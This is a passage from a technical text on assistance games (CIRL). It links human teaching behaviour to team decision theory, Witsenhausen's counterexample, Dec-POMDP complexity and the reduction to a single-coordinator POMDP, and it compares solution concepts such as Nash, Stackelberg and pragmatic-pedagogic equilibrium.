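The second experiment, with 58 people, was close to an apprenticeship game. Each of three tile colors was either safe or deducted points, and the demonstrators knew which. Those asked to show earned points for their own path, plus whatever another person later earned on a different grid after watching them. People only doing the task took efficient routes, while those showing took detours to cross several kinds of safe tile, stayed on colored tiles when white ones were available, and sometimes looped back and forth between two safe colors.

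Ho and colleagues then gave the recorded paths to a standard IRL algorithm, which assumes that the demonstrator is simply doing the task. In this experiment, the algorithm learned the rewards better from people who were showing the task than from people who were just doing it, even though showing violates that assumption.

Their model of a teacher differs from H in an assistance game. It makes a path more likely the more strongly an observer would infer the correct reward from it, with no separate term for the points lost along the way. It therefore predicts some loops that H would avoid if each extra step lost enough points.

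## Teams whose members know different things: results from economics and control theory

People who take a detour to show someone which tiles are safe choose their actions partly to inform that person. Economists and control engineers began studying such choices in the 1950s. They used the term "team" for a group of decision-makers who share one payoff but have different information.

### The team problem

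The economist Jacob Marschak proposed the theory of teams. In *Elements for a Theory of Teams* (1955), he considered a general science of organizations too big to attempt at once, so he began with a particularly simple kind of organization, one whose members all want the same thing. A firm like this still has to decide who should know what, and what each person should do with what they know. Marschak and Roy Radner developed the theory in their 1972 book *Economic Theory of Teams*.

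In the notation of control theory, chance first determines a random quantity ξ. Member i observes z_i and takes an action u_i = γ_i(z_i), where γ_i is that member's decision rule, or policy. The team problem is to choose all the rules together so as to minimize the expected value of a shared cost, which depends on ξ and everyone's actions. (Control theorists usually minimize a cost where economists maximize a payoff.)

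A set of rules is person-by-person optimal if no member can lower the expected cost by changing only their own rule. In game theory, such a set is a Nash equilibrium of the team. Every team optimum has this property, but a set of rules can have it without being a team optimum.

Suppose two branches of a bakery serve the same town. Tomorrow's demand will differ from normal by d, which is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Each manager gets a forecast y_i = d + v_i, where the errors v₁ and v₂ are independent and also have variance 1, and then changes production by u_i. The cost is

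(d − u₁ − u₂)² + u₁² + u₂²

The first term penalizes making too much or too little in total, and the other two penalize departures from routine. Setting the derivative with respect to u₁ to zero gives the first manager's best choice:

2u₁ = E[d | y₁] − E[u₂ | y₁]

Error makes up half the variance of each forecast, so the first manager expects both the demand d and the other forecast y₂ to be y₁/2. If the second manager's rule is u₂ = a·y₂, the first manager's best response is u₁ = (1 − a)y₁/4. The two rules are the same when a = (1 − a)/4, so a = 1/5. Each branch should change production by a fifth of its forecast.

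| What the managers do | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Ignore the forecasts | 1 |
| Each estimates d, then acts as if the estimate were certain | 0.611 |
| Each responds by a fifth of the forecast | 0.6 |
| Share both forecasts before acting | 0.556 |
| Know d exactly | 0.333 |

Each manager should expect the other branch to respond only half as strongly as their own. The rule in the second row is a natural mistake because it assumes an equal response. If both managers knew d, each would produce d/3 more, and the rule substitutes the estimate y_i/2 for d, so each produces y_i/6 more. The table also shows that a phone call in which the managers share their forecasts is worth 0.044.

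### When person-by-person optimality is enough

If two drivers both keep right, their choices are person-by-person optimal even if keeping left would be better for both, because neither can switch alone without a crash. Choices among a few discrete options often have person-by-person optima that are not the best joint choice, and a cost with kinks can have them too. Suppose two members each choose a number, and the cost is |u₁ − u₂| + ½|u₁ + u₂ − 2|. If both choose 0, the cost is 1, and either member would raise it by changing their number alone, even though it would be 0 if both chose 1.

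Radner found conditions that exclude these traps in *Team Decision Problems* (working paper 1955, journal version 1962). The cost must be convex and differentiable in all the actions jointly, and the expected cost must stay finite under small changes to the rules. Under these conditions, the team's rules are optimal if no member can lower the expected cost by making a small change alone. *Optimal Solutions to Infinite-Player Stochastic Teams and Mean-Field Teams* (2018) notes that the finiteness condition fails in some applications. Krainak and colleagues found weaker conditions for those cases.

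The best-known consequence is that teams with a strictly convex quadratic cost and normally distributed (Gaussian) information have unique, linear optimal rules. *Multi-Objective Linear Quadratic Team Optimization* (2012) gives a short proof, which the bakery example illustrates. Half the derivative of the cost with respect to u₁ is 2u₁ + u₂ − d. When both managers respond by a fifth, this quantity is uncorrelated with y₁. Uncorrelated variables that are jointly Gaussian are independent, so y₁ contains no information about whether the first branch should have made more or less. Therefore, no nonlinear rule based on y₁ can improve on the linear one.

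*Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* cites a proof by Tsitsiklis and Athans that the general problem, without such special structure, is NP-hard.

Radner's theorem also requires the team to be static. Gupta, Yüksel and colleagues, in *On the Existence of Optimal Policies* (2014), define a team as static if only chance determines what each member observes. The bakery team is static because neither manager's production affects the other's forecast.

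### Witsenhausen's counterexample

Some control theorists conjectured that linear rules would still be enough when one member's action does affect what another observes. Witsenhausen (1968), in *A Counterexample in Stochastic Optimum Control*, refuted this with a problem that has only two decisions:

1. Chance draws a number x₀ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ². The first controller sees x₀ exactly and adds u₁, so that x₁ = x₀ + u₁.
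2. The second controller sees only y = x₁ + v, where the noise v has variance 1. It subtracts u₂, leaving x₂ = x₁ − u₂.

The cost is k²u₁² + x₂². The first controller has full information, but its action is penalized. The second controller's action is not penalized, but it has to estimate x₁. Like the bakery problem, this one is linear, quadratic and Gaussian, but here u₁ affects y.

Researchers have most often studied the values k = 0.2 and σ = 5. If the first controller does nothing, the second can estimate x₀ from y, and the expected cost is 25/26, or about 0.962. If the first controller cancels x₀ completely, the cost is 0.04 × 25 = 1. Witsenhausen's formula gives the lowest cost for linear rules as 1 − k², or 0.96, which is only slightly better than either option. The first controller can achieve this by shrinking x₀ by about 4% or by shrinking it to about 4% of its original size.

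The first controller can do much better by making x₁ easy to recognize. Suppose it moves every positive x₀ to 5 and every negative x₀ to −5, at an average cost of 0.404. The second controller then only has to distinguish 5 from −5 through noise with a standard deviation of 1, so it almost never errs.

More levels reduce the cost further. Suppose the first controller rounds x₀ to the nearest multiple of 7, and the second picks the multiple of 7 nearest to y. The first controller then moves x₀ by less, and its expected cost is 0.04 × 49/12, or about 0.163. The second controller picks the wrong multiple about once in 2,000 tries, which adds about 0.023.

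| First controller's rule | Expected total cost |
|---|---|
| Best linear rule | 0.96 |
| Move to 5 or −5 | 0.404 |
| Round to the nearest multiple of 7 | about 0.19 |
| Numerically optimized rule (Kron and colleagues) | 0.16692462 |

The last figure comes from *Iterative Source-Channel Coding Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, by Kron, Gattami and colleagues (2012). It was the lowest known at the time and is 83% below the best linear cost. According to doc.surf's *Witsenhausen's counterexample*, the best known results for these values come from a search algorithm that Tseng and Tang proposed in 2017.

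So the first controller's action is also a signal. Witsenhausen described the designer's task as a compromise between keeping the first correction small and giving the second controller an informative observation. He proved that an optimal pair of rules exists but could not find one, and his computer experiments suggested a large, possibly infinite, number of stationary points.

Witsenhausen proved that if one controller keeps its rule from the best linear pair, the other's best response is also linear. The pair is therefore person-by-person optimal, meaning that neither controller can do better by changing its rule alone. Yet its cost is nearly six times that of the best rules that Kron and colleagues found. To reduce the cost that far, both controllers must change their rules together, with the first rounding and the second expecting rounded numbers.

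Nonlinear rules don't always outperform linear ones. For k = σ = 1, *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure* (2025) found numerically that the best cost matches that of linear rules, apart from small errors. *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (2026) studies where linear rules stop being optimal.

Linear rules can also be optimal when the first controller can signal to the second. In *Stochastic Teams with Nonclassical Information Revisited* (1987), Bansal and Basar studied a family of two-stage problems that includes Witsenhausen's and showed that linear rules are optimal whenever the cost contains no product of the two decisions. Witsenhausen's cost contains one, because expanding (x₀ + u₁ − u₂)² produces −2u₁u₂. If the second controller had to estimate the original x₀ instead, the cost would be k²u₁² + (x₀ − u₂)², which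 has no such product. The first controller could still make x₀ easier to estimate, and a linear rule would be the best way to do so.

### Partially nested information

If the second controller also knew x₀, the difficulty would disappear, because the first could do nothing, the second could subtract x₀, and the cost would be zero. Ho and Chu (1972) turned this observation into a general condition in *Team Decision Theory and Information Structures in Optimal Control Problems*. An information structure is partially nested if, whenever one member's action can affect what another observes, directly or through other members, the second knows everything the first knew when acting.

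Suppose the second bakery branch bases its forecast on the price of flour, and a large order by the first branch raises that price. If the second manager has also seen the first manager's forecast, the information is partially nested. Ho and Chu's argument then goes as follows:

1. The managers have agreed on their rules in advance, so the second can calculate what the first ordered.
2. The second manager subtracts the effect of that order from the price.
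3. What remains depends only on chance, so the team is equivalent to a static one.
4. If the cost is quadratic and the information is linear and Gaussian, Radner's theorem applies and the optimal rules are linear.

The second manager no longer learns anything new from the first order. Without access to the first forecast, the second manager couldn't separate the effect of the order from ordinary movements in the price, and the first manager might order more or less to influence the second's estimate.

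A single controller with a perfect memory satisfies the condition because it retains all its earlier information. This is why linear rules had worked in standard control problems. Two controllers who share their observations one step late also satisfy it if their actions take at least one step to affect each other's observations. Roughly, the condition requires information to spread between controllers at least as fast as the effects of their actions.

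The first three steps don't depend on the form of the cost. Ho and Chu note that these steps don't require Gaussian variables either, and that the observations need not be linear if the effects of earlier actions can still be removed. The steps do require deterministic rules, because if the first manager tossed a coin, knowing the forecast would not reveal the order. *Joint Communication-Control Strategy Optimization with Partially Nested Information Structures* (2026) uses the same condition and states the linear result for any number of agents acting over many time steps.

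### Where the CIRL game belongs

A CIRL game is a team problem with two members. Before acting at step t, R knows the history h_t of states and actions, and H knows both h_t and θ. Checking Ho and Chu's condition requires tracing the effects of H's actions on R and of R's actions on H.

R's action at step t affects what H sees at step t + 1. By then H knows everything R knew at step t, so the condition holds from R to H. H's action at step t also becomes part of what R knows at step t + 1, but H chose it knowing θ, which R still doesn't know. The condition therefore fails from H to R, and the game is not partially nested. Gupta and colleagues call such an information structure nonclassical.

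| Problem | Whose action affects whose information | What the affected member lacks | Information structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bakery with independent forecasts | No one's | Not applicable | Static |
| One controller with perfect memory | Its own, at later steps | Nothing | Partially nested |
| Witsenhausen's problem | The first controller's affects the second's | x₀ | Nonclassical |
| CIRL game | H's and R's affect each other's | R lacks θ | Nonclassical |
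| CIRL game with H's policy fixed | R's own, at later steps | Nothing | Partially nested |

There are two exceptions. If the starting state reveals θ, R knows everything H knows. If the game lasts one step and both players move at once, neither can react to the other, so the team is static.

A team is not partially nested merely because one member knows more than the other. In *Structural Results and Explicit Solution for Two-Player LQG Systems* (2013), Player 2 knows everything Player 1 knows, and only Player 1's actions affect the other player's information. That structure is partially nested because the player whose information is affected is the better-informed one. In a CIRL game, the better-informed player, H, also affects R's information through her actions, and R could learn nothing from her otherwise.

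The incentive to teach comes from this second direction. Ho and Chu's condition for an optimal decision includes how an action affects later members' information and therefore what they do. This is why H sometimes makes one of each item in the office-supplies game even though she slightly prefers one kind. If R knew θ, its response wouldn't depend on what she made, and she would make the kind she prefers.

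A nonclassical information structure makes teaching possible, but the payoffs determine whether it is worthwhile. For example, the cooking game with two recipes is also nonclassical, yet one of its optimal policy pairs involves no signalling.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues make part of this connection themselves, listing the work of Radner and Ho as related research on cooperation and describing actions in an assistance game as having a "dual role", as a means of earning reward and as signals. The classification of CIRL above and the parallel with Witsenhausen's problem, in which x₀ corresponds to θ, come from comparing Ho and Chu's definition with that of the game.

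The parallel has limits. In Witsenhausen's problem, noise makes signalling difficult, whereas in a CIRL game R sees H's action exactly. If H's actions could be any real number, she could encode θ in distant decimal places with almost no loss of reward. Teaching reduces reward in the examples above because H has only a few actions and little time. Results about linear rules are also of little use for a game whose actions are pressing buttons or preparing tomatoes. Discrete actions lack the convexity that Radner's theorem requires, so person-by-person optimality doesn't guarantee a team optimum.

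If H's policy is fixed, R faces a problem for one decision-maker with a perfect memory, and the same is true for H if R's policy is fixed. An obvious way to search for good policies is to solve these two simpler problems in turn until neither policy changes. This works in the office-supplies game, but in Witsenhausen's problem a search that starts from the best pair of linear policies stays there.

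## The game as a Dec-POMDP and its reduction to one decision-maker

A planner who chooses both players' policies together can't get stuck in the way that a search over one policy at a time can. For most teams with private information, that planner's problem is very large, but for a CIRL game it is a POMDP with no more hidden states than the game itself. Writing the game as a decentralized POMDP (Dec-POMDP), the general model for such teams, shows where the difference comes from.

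### The definition

Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2000), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, had in mind teams such as two robots that push a box together, each with only its own sensors and little time to communicate. A Dec-POMDP for m agents has these parts:

- a set S of states, with a known start state;
- a set of actions A^i for each agent i;
- a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state s′ given the state and all the agents' actions;
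- a shared reward, which depends on the state and all the actions;
- a set of possible observations Ω^i for each agent i;
- an observation function O(o¹, …, o^m | a¹, …, a^m, s′), which gives the probability that the agents observe o¹, …, o^m after their actions have led to s′.

A Dec-POMDP with one agent is a POMDP. Agent i's policy maps the agent's observations so far to an action, and a joint policy consists of one such policy per agent. A single planner may work out the whole joint policy in advance, but each agent must then act only on its own observations.

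| Part of the Dec-POMDP | In a CIRL game |
|---|---|
| Agents | H and R |
| State | The pair (s, θ) |
| Start state | A dummy state, from which the first transition draws s₀ and θ according to P₀ |
| Actions | A^H and A^R |
| Transitions | T(s, a^H, a^R, s′) for the world state, while θ stays the same |
| Reward | R(s, a^H, a^R; θ) |
| H's observation | s′, θ and both players' last actions |
| R's observation | s′ and both players' last actions |

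The last two rows differ only in θ. A common mistake is to list θ among H's observations but leave it out of the state, which would make the reward depend on something outside the model's state.

Bernstein and colleagues call a Dec-POMDP a Dec-MDP when the agents' combined observations always reveal the state. Every CIRL game is a Dec-MDP because H's observations alone reveal the state.

### How hard Dec-POMDPs are

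Suppose we want to know whether some joint policy earns at least a given total reward within a fixed number of steps smaller than the number of states. Bernstein and colleagues proved that this problem is NEXP-complete for two or more agents. NEXP (nondeterministic exponential time) contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time, even if the solution is exponentially long. In a Dec-POMDP, the solution is a joint policy, which needs an entry for every sequence of observations an agent might make. "Complete" means that the problem is in NEXP and every other problem in NEXP can be converted into it in polynomial time.

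The proof starts from a tiling problem. Given some types of tile, rules about which types may lie next to each other, and a number n, can the tiles cover an n × n floor without breaking the rules? In the corresponding Dec-POMDP, each agent sees one randomly chosen square of the floor and names a tile for it. The agents lose a point if they name different tiles for the same square, if they name tiles for neighbouring squares that break the rules, or if the first agent names the wrong tile for the top left corner, whose type is fixed. Because neither agent sees the other's square, they can be sure of losing nothing only if they have agreed beforehand on a complete, valid floor.

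The game is tiny compared with the policies it requires. For n = 1,024, picking the two squares takes 40 coin tosses, but each agent's policy must assign a tile to each of 1,048,576 squares.

The theorem implies, without any unproved assumption, that the Dec-POMDP problem has no polynomial-time algorithm, because some problems in NEXP are known to have none. Nobody has proved the same for POMDPs, which are PSPACE-complete.

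The other consequence, doubly exponential running time, does rest on an assumption. Bernstein and colleagues write that any algorithm will "most likely" take doubly exponential time in the worst case, roughly 2^(2^n), whereas exact algorithms for finite-horizon POMDPs take exponential time. If P equals NP, exponential time is enough for every problem in NEXP. P versus NP was still open in November 2026, according to the Computational Complexity blog post *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call general Dec-POMDP algorithms doubly exponential, without the "most likely". That is a fair description of the known algorithms, but nobody has proved that every possible algorithm must take that long in the worst case.

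A result from October 2026 changes the estimate slightly. It refuted the exponential time hypothesis, the conjecture that the logic problem 3-SAT needs exponential time, and led to a faster way of simulating nondeterministic computations. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives a bound on the time needed to simulate 2^n nondeterministic steps. Ignoring smaller factors, the exponent falls from 2^n to about 2^n/√n, so the time is still doubly exponential.

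The tiling proof doesn't carry over to CIRL games because it requires that neither agent know the other's square. If the first agent saw both squares, it could choose a tile to fit the one the second would name, and the pair could pass the test without a valid floor. H is like that first agent, since she knows everything R knows. Being a Dec-MDP would not have been enough to exempt CIRL games from the hardness result, because Bernstein and colleagues proved in 2000 that Dec-MDPs are NEXP-complete for three or more agents, and a journal version in 2002 extended this to two.

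### An imagined coordinator

In *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012) give a general method for turning a team problem into a problem for one decision-maker. They divide what the members know into common information, which all of them have, and private information. They imagine a coordinator who sees only the common information. Because the right action for a member may depend on private information, the coordinator gives each member a rule, called a prescription, that assigns an action to each value the member's private information might take.

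In a simple version of the bakery with two branches, both managers see the same weather forecast, good or bad. Each also sees whether their own order book is full or thin, and decides whether to bake extra. A manager can face four situations, so each has 2⁴ = 16 possible policies, and there are 256 pairs to compare. A coordinator who has seen the forecast only has to tell each manager what to do with a full order book and with a thin one, so there are four possible rules per manager and 16 pairs of rules. The coordinator can deal with the two forecasts separately, and so has only 16 + 16 = 32 pairs to compare. Nayyar and colleagues give these counts for any problem with this structure.

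The team can achieve exactly the same results with the coordinator as without one, so the best coordinator strategy has the same expected reward as the best joint policy. The coordinator's choices depend only on common information, so every member can work out what it would prescribe and then follow their own rule. Conversely, once the common information is fixed, each member's part of any joint policy is a rule from private information to an action, which the coordinator could have prescribed.

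The coordinator's problem is a POMDP. Its actions are sets of rules, and its hidden state is the state of the world and the members' private information. As in any POMDP, the coordinator only has to carry forward its belief about the hidden state. The tutorial *Decentralized stochastic control* (2013) lists variants of the method for particular patterns of information sharing, such as when controllers learn the full state after a delay.

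Analysing the coordinator's problem shows that H and R lose nothing if they both ignore the rest of the history. Nayyar and colleagues point out that analysing one member at a time would not reveal this. If H's policy uses the entire history, R may need all of it too to predict her.

### The coordinator in a CIRL game

In a CIRL game, the common information consists of the states and both players' past actions. H's private information is θ, and R has none, so its rule is just an action. Each step then goes as follows:

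1. The coordinator sees the state s and has a belief b about θ. It picks an action a^R and a decision rule δ, which assigns one of H's actions to each value of θ.
2. H takes the action δ(θ), and R takes a^R.
3. The coordinator sees H's action a^H and the next state s′.
4. It rules out every θ for which δ(θ) is not a^H, and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1.

The value of the best plan satisfies

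V(s, b) = max Σ b(θ) [R(s, δ(θ), a^R; θ) + γ Σ T(s, δ(θ), a^R, s′) V(s′, b′)]

where the maximum is over δ and a^R, the outer sum is over θ, and the inner sum is over s′. The new belief b′ is the one that follows from seeing δ(θ). When H's policy was fixed, her action probabilities appeared in this equation as a given. Now her rule is one of the things to choose.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this construction to prove that every CIRL game reduces to a POMDP with |S| · |Θ| hidden states. In their version of the cooking game, the state records zero, one or two units of each of three ingredients, which gives 27 world states and, with two recipes, 54 hidden states. In a general Dec-POMDP, the hidden state also has to include each agent's private observations. If H privately saw one of four signals at every step, the coordinator would need a belief over more than a million possible signal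 sequences after ten steps.

As printed, the theorem says only that for any policy pair, some policy in the POMDP earns the same reward. That would leave open the possibility that the coordinator does better than any real pair, which would then be unable to carry out its optimal plan. The proof in Hadfield-Menell's dissertation also shows the converse, that for any policy in the POMDP, some policy pair earns the same reward. R sees everything the coordinator sees, so it can simulate the coordinator and take the prescribed action. H can also simulate the coordinator and apply the rule it prescribes to her θ.

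Because R and the coordinator have the same information, they also have the same belief. It follows that some optimal pair of policies has the form

π^H : S × Δ(Θ) × Θ → A^H

π^R : S × Δ(Θ) → A^R

where Δ(Θ) is the set of probability distributions over Θ. The result concerns only *some* optimal pair. It doesn't imply that R's best response to an arbitrary human depends on nothing but the state and the belief.

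### Rules that separate and rules that pool

With two recipes, a rule assigns them either different actions or the same action. In the cooking game, R initially assigns probability 1/2 to each recipe. Suppose its first action is to prepare meat.

| Rule for H | What H does | New belief in "sandwich" |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for a sandwich, prepare tomatoes for soup | Waits | 1 |
| | Prepares tomatoes | 0 |
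| Prepare bread for either | Prepares bread | 1/2 |

After the separating rule, R knows the recipe, so the meal is ready after two rounds, for the optimal value of 0.95², or 0.9025.

Both recipes need bread. After the pooling rule, a sandwich needs one more unit of bread, soup needs two units of tomatoes, and R doesn't know which meal to finish. If R prepares tomatoes, it spoils the sandwich. Its best choice is to wait while H prepares what she needs and learn the recipe from that. A sandwich is then ready after two rounds and soup after three, for an average value of (0.9025 + 0.8574)/2, or about 0.88. If the game ended after two rounds, the soup would not be ready, and the value would fall to about 0.45.

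With more than two values of θ, a rule can distinguish some values while grouping others together. In the earlier game with four goals and two buttons, the first rule might assign the left button to goals 1 and 2 and the right button to goals 3 and 4. After a left press, only goals 1 and 2 remain possible, and the next rule can assign a different button to each. The second rule depends on the first press only through the belief.

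These beliefs change in a simpler way than they do with a noisy human. In the earlier example, her choice of bread raised the belief in "sandwich" only to 0.75. No decision rule has this effect, because it assigns one definite action to each θ. An action either rules a θ out or leaves its probability unchanged relative to the others that remain. (Letting H toss a coin wouldn't help, since the pair could do at least as well by fixing the outcome in advance.)

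From a given start, the belief is therefore always the prior restricted to the values of θ that are still possible. With two recipes there are only three such beliefs, and with ten there are at most 1,023. If S and Θ are finite, the coordinator faces a finite MDP, which has 27 × 3 = 81 combinations of state and belief in the two-recipe game. This matters when the game has an infinite horizon, because a finite MDP with γ below 1 can always be solved exactly, whereas Bernstein and colleagues note that infinite-horizon POMDPs are undecidable under several criteria of optimality, so no algorithm solves them all.

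### Counting the coordinator's choices

The reduction keeps the number of hidden states small but gives the coordinator a large number of actions. There are |A^H|^|Θ| decision rules for H, and the coordinator can combine each with any of R's actions. In the cooking game, each player has four actions, so the coordinator has 4^|Θ| × 4.

| Recipes | Rules for H | Coordinator's choices at each step |
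|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4² = 16 | 64 |
| 3 | 4³ = 64 | 256 |
| 5 | 4⁵ = 1,024 | 4,096 |
| 10 | 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 | 4,194,304 |

(Hadfield-Menell's dissertation prints 32 choices for two recipes, but its own formula gives 4² × 4 = 64.)

Malik and colleagues removed the factor |A^H|^|Θ| by computing H's best reply to R's plan for each θ during planning, instead of listing all her rules. The dissertation reports timings for a version with two ingredients and three actions per player. Standard value iteration, an exact method for POMDPs, took 4.4 seconds with two recipes and 395 seconds with three, and ran out of memory with four. The modified method took 0.07 seconds with two recipes, 0.11 seconds with three, and 0.31 seconds with six. With three ingredients, the standard method had not finished after two hours, while the modified one took five seconds.

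Even without this improvement, the large number of rules doesn't make CIRL games as hard as general Dec-POMDPs are believed to be. A rule is a list of |Θ| actions, so a computer can try the rules one after another and reuse the same memory each time. If the horizon is no longer than the number of states, it can decide whether some policy pair reaches a given reward using polynomial memory, so the problem is in PSPACE, like the corresponding problem for POMDPs. The computation may still take exponential time.

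### What the theorem assumes about people

The coordinator chooses a whole plan before H learns θ, and the theorem assumes that both players will follow it. This is reasonable for two robots from the same factory, because their designer can install both halves of the plan, but an assistant's designer can install only the assistant's half. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write that programming both actors is "clearly infeasible in reality", though they think the optimal pair of policies might help train people to be better teachers. The theorem also gives the players no way to settle on the same plan if several are optimal.

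The optimal plan can leave R without instructions if H makes a mistake. Suppose H's rule is to wait if the goal is a sandwich and prepare tomatoes if it is soup, but H prepares bread by mistake. No θ is consistent with that action, so the denominator in Bayes' rule is zero and R's new belief is undefined. This never happens in the coordinator's problem, because H always follows the coordinator's rules, but it will happen to an assistant in a real kitchen.

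A designer can fill the gap by assuming that H takes every action with nonzero probability. Malik and colleagues' method allows this because it can replace H's best reply with the exp(βQ) model, where Q accounts for how R plans to respond. Bread then has a nonzero probability under both recipes, and R can update its belief as usual.

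## Choosing what counts as a solution: joint optimum, equilibrium or best response

The coordinator's plan covers both players, but an assistant's designer can program only R. How good a policy for R is then depends on what H does, and different assumptions about H lead to different definitions of a solution. With J(π^H, π^R) as the expected shared reward, the main ones are:

- A pair is jointly optimal if no other pair has a higher J.
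- R's policy is a best response to π^H if no other assistant policy has a higher J with that π^H. H's best responses to π^R are defined likewise.
- A pair is a Nash equilibrium if each policy is a best response to the other.
- R's policy is an optimal commitment, or Stackelberg solution, if it achieves the highest J when H learns it in advance and then plays a best response to it.

Every jointly optimal pair of policies is a Nash equilibrium, because no other pair yields a higher payoff and so neither player can gain by changing policy alone. This relies on the players sharing a payoff. In a game with conflicting payoffs, a player may gain by deviating from the outcome with the highest total payoff.

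A Nash equilibrium need not be a joint optimum, because it rules out only the improvements that one player can make alone. In a team, this condition is the same as person-by-person optimality.

### Opposite codes for staples and paperclips

In the jointly optimal pair for the office-supplies game, H makes two staples if she clearly prefers staples, and R makes 90 more. Suppose H and R have instead settled on the opposite code, in which two paperclips are a request for staples and two staples a request for paperclips. H's choices then have these results:

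- Two paperclips lead to 90 staples, for a total of 2θ + 90(1 − θ) = 90 − 88θ.
- One of each leads to 50 of each, for a total of 51.
- Two staples lead to 90 paperclips, for a total of 2(1 − θ) + 90θ = 2 + 88θ.

H should make two paperclips if θ is below 39/88 (about 0.443), two staples if it is above 49/88 (about 0.557), and one of each in between. When R sees two paperclips, the mean of θ is about 0.22, so making 90 staples is its best choice. Neither player can gain by changing its policy alone, so this pair of policies is an equilibrium too.

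Under the opposite code, the total falls linearly from 90 to 51 as θ rises from 0 to 39/88, for an average of 70.5. It stays at 51 until θ reaches 49/88, and above that it again averages 70.5. The expected total is therefore (78/88) × 70.5 + (10/88) × 51, or about 68.28. The ordinary code, in which each item is a request for more of the same, has a slightly higher expected total of about 69.27, because under the opposite code the two items H makes herself are usually the kind she doesn't want.

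The loss is far greater if the players use different codes.

| | R uses the ordinary code | R uses the opposite code |
|---|---|---|
| H uses the ordinary code | 69.27 | 24.80 |
| H uses the opposite code | 23.87 | 68.28 |

In both mismatches, the pair earns less than half of the 51.5 it gets when R ignores H, so R should follow a code only if it is confident enough that H is using it. R's best choice depends on q, the probability it assigns to H using the ordinary code. R should follow that code if q is above about 0.6, follow the opposite code if q is below about 0.4, and otherwise make the mixed batch whatever H does.

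There are six ways to match H's three choices with R's three batches. The same calculation shows that all six are equilibria, with values from 68.28 to 69.27.

An equilibrium can also depend on how R would respond to an action H never takes. For example, if R would respond to one of each by making 90 staples, H never gains by making one of each, so expert demonstrations and R's response to them are an equilibrium worth 69. A little noise in H's choices removes this problem, as it does the gap in the 2016 proof.

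Even the jointly optimal pair of policies may not be unique. In an example from *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, H can press a red or a blue button to ask for a red or a blue object. Matching the colors and reversing them work equally well, as long as both players expect the same convention. People tend to settle on matching because it is more obvious, which makes it what game theorists call a focal point, but nothing in the definition of the game favors it. This is why Hadfield-Menell and colleagues distinguish computing an optimal pair from "solving" a CIRL game. A real assistant must also handle uncertainty about which policy its partner is using.

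### Letting the assistant commit first

R can avoid a mismatch by committing to a policy π^R and telling H what it is. If H plays a best response, the pair earns the maximum of J over all human policies for that π^R. R's best commitment therefore earns the maximum of J over all pairs of policies. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues state the general result that, in common-interest games, the best equilibrium is also the Stackelberg equilibrium for either player. If H has several best responses, it doesn't matter which she picks, since they all give both players the same reward.

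In the office-supplies game, R would announce the ordinary code and the pair would earn 69.27. R could explain that code in a sentence, but when a policy depends on a long history, H may have no practical way to learn what R has committed to.

Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games*, studied an assistant that does not know the reward function or see any rewards. At the start of each episode, the assistant commits to a policy and announces it, and the human responds with her own. In one simulation, the human moves a cart around a grid of 49 cells with locked doors between them, and the assistant can unlock two doors at a time. Only the human knows where the three prizes are. By choosing which doors to open, the assistant in effect designs a maze, then watches the human's route through it.

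This helps with the ambiguity of inverse reinforcement learning, since a reward function that explains her route through one maze may fail to explain her route through another. If the human responds optimally and the assistant's policies can produce any transition probabilities, one well-chosen policy reveals the reward function up to scaling and an added constant. Few assistants have that much control over the world, as Kleine Büning and colleagues acknowledge. Their algorithm, which needs less control, repeatedly picks a reward function that fits all the responses so far and commits to an optimal policy for it. In simulations, after a few episodes, the algorithm lost much less reward than inferring the reward function only from the human's response to the first policy.

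With an imperfect human, the best commitment may earn less than the joint optimum, and Kleine Büning and colleagues prove that there may be no single commitment that is best from every state. To see why, suppose H follows the exp(βQ) model with β = 1 and chooses between a room with a prize worth 2 and a side room where R can give her 1 or nothing.

| What R will do in the side room | Chance that H goes for the 2 | Expected reward |
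|---|---|---|
| Give her 1 | 73% | 1.73 |
| Give her nothing | 88% | 1.76 |

If the game starts before H's choice, R should commit to giving her nothing in the side room, because this makes the mistake less tempting. But if the game starts in the side room, R should give her the 1. Ordinary dynamic programming can't find the best commitment, because it chooses the best action in the side room without considering how that affects H's earlier choice. R also has to be able to bind itself, because once H has made the mistake, withholding the 1 only reduces their reward.

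### Pragmatic-pedagogic equilibrium

Without a commitment from R, an imperfect human can still take R's inferences into account. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* defines an equilibrium for this case. H sees R's current action a^R and chooses her own with probability proportional to

exp(β Q(s, b, a^H, a^R; θ))

The formula resembles IRL's model of a noisy human, but Q now includes the effect of the human's action on R's belief b and on R's later help. This makes her "pedagogic". R is "pragmatic", a term linguists use for a listener who considers why a speaker chose certain words. It updates its belief assuming that she follows this formula, then takes the action with the highest expected Q.

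The probabilities with which H chooses her actions depend on how R will interpret them, and the correct interpretation depends on those probabilities. A solution is a set of probabilities and an interpretation that are consistent with each other. There may be more than one, and Fisac and his coauthors compute one by working backwards from the last step. If β is finite, the solution is not a Nash equilibrium, because H sometimes takes an inferior action. As β grows, she comes closer to playing a best response.

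They tested this in a simulated kitchen with four recipes and compared it with standard IRL, in which H acts as an expert and R assumes that she does. The table shows the share of meals that were correct.

| Human | Standard IRL | Pragmatic-pedagogic |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

Both players' policies differ between the columns, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain comes from a better assistant and how much from a human who teaches. In a smaller example with two recipes, the gain comes only from the assistant. H wants soup, but R starts out thinking she wants salad. In both solutions, H waits when someone who wanted salad would have added spinach. Only the pragmatic R infers from this that she wants soup and completes it.

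### Taking turns to improve

Another way to look for an equilibrium is iterated best response, in which the designer improves one player's policy at a time. Because the players share the same payoff, the value never falls. If there are finitely many policies and the designer changes one only when that raises the value, the search must end at an equilibrium.

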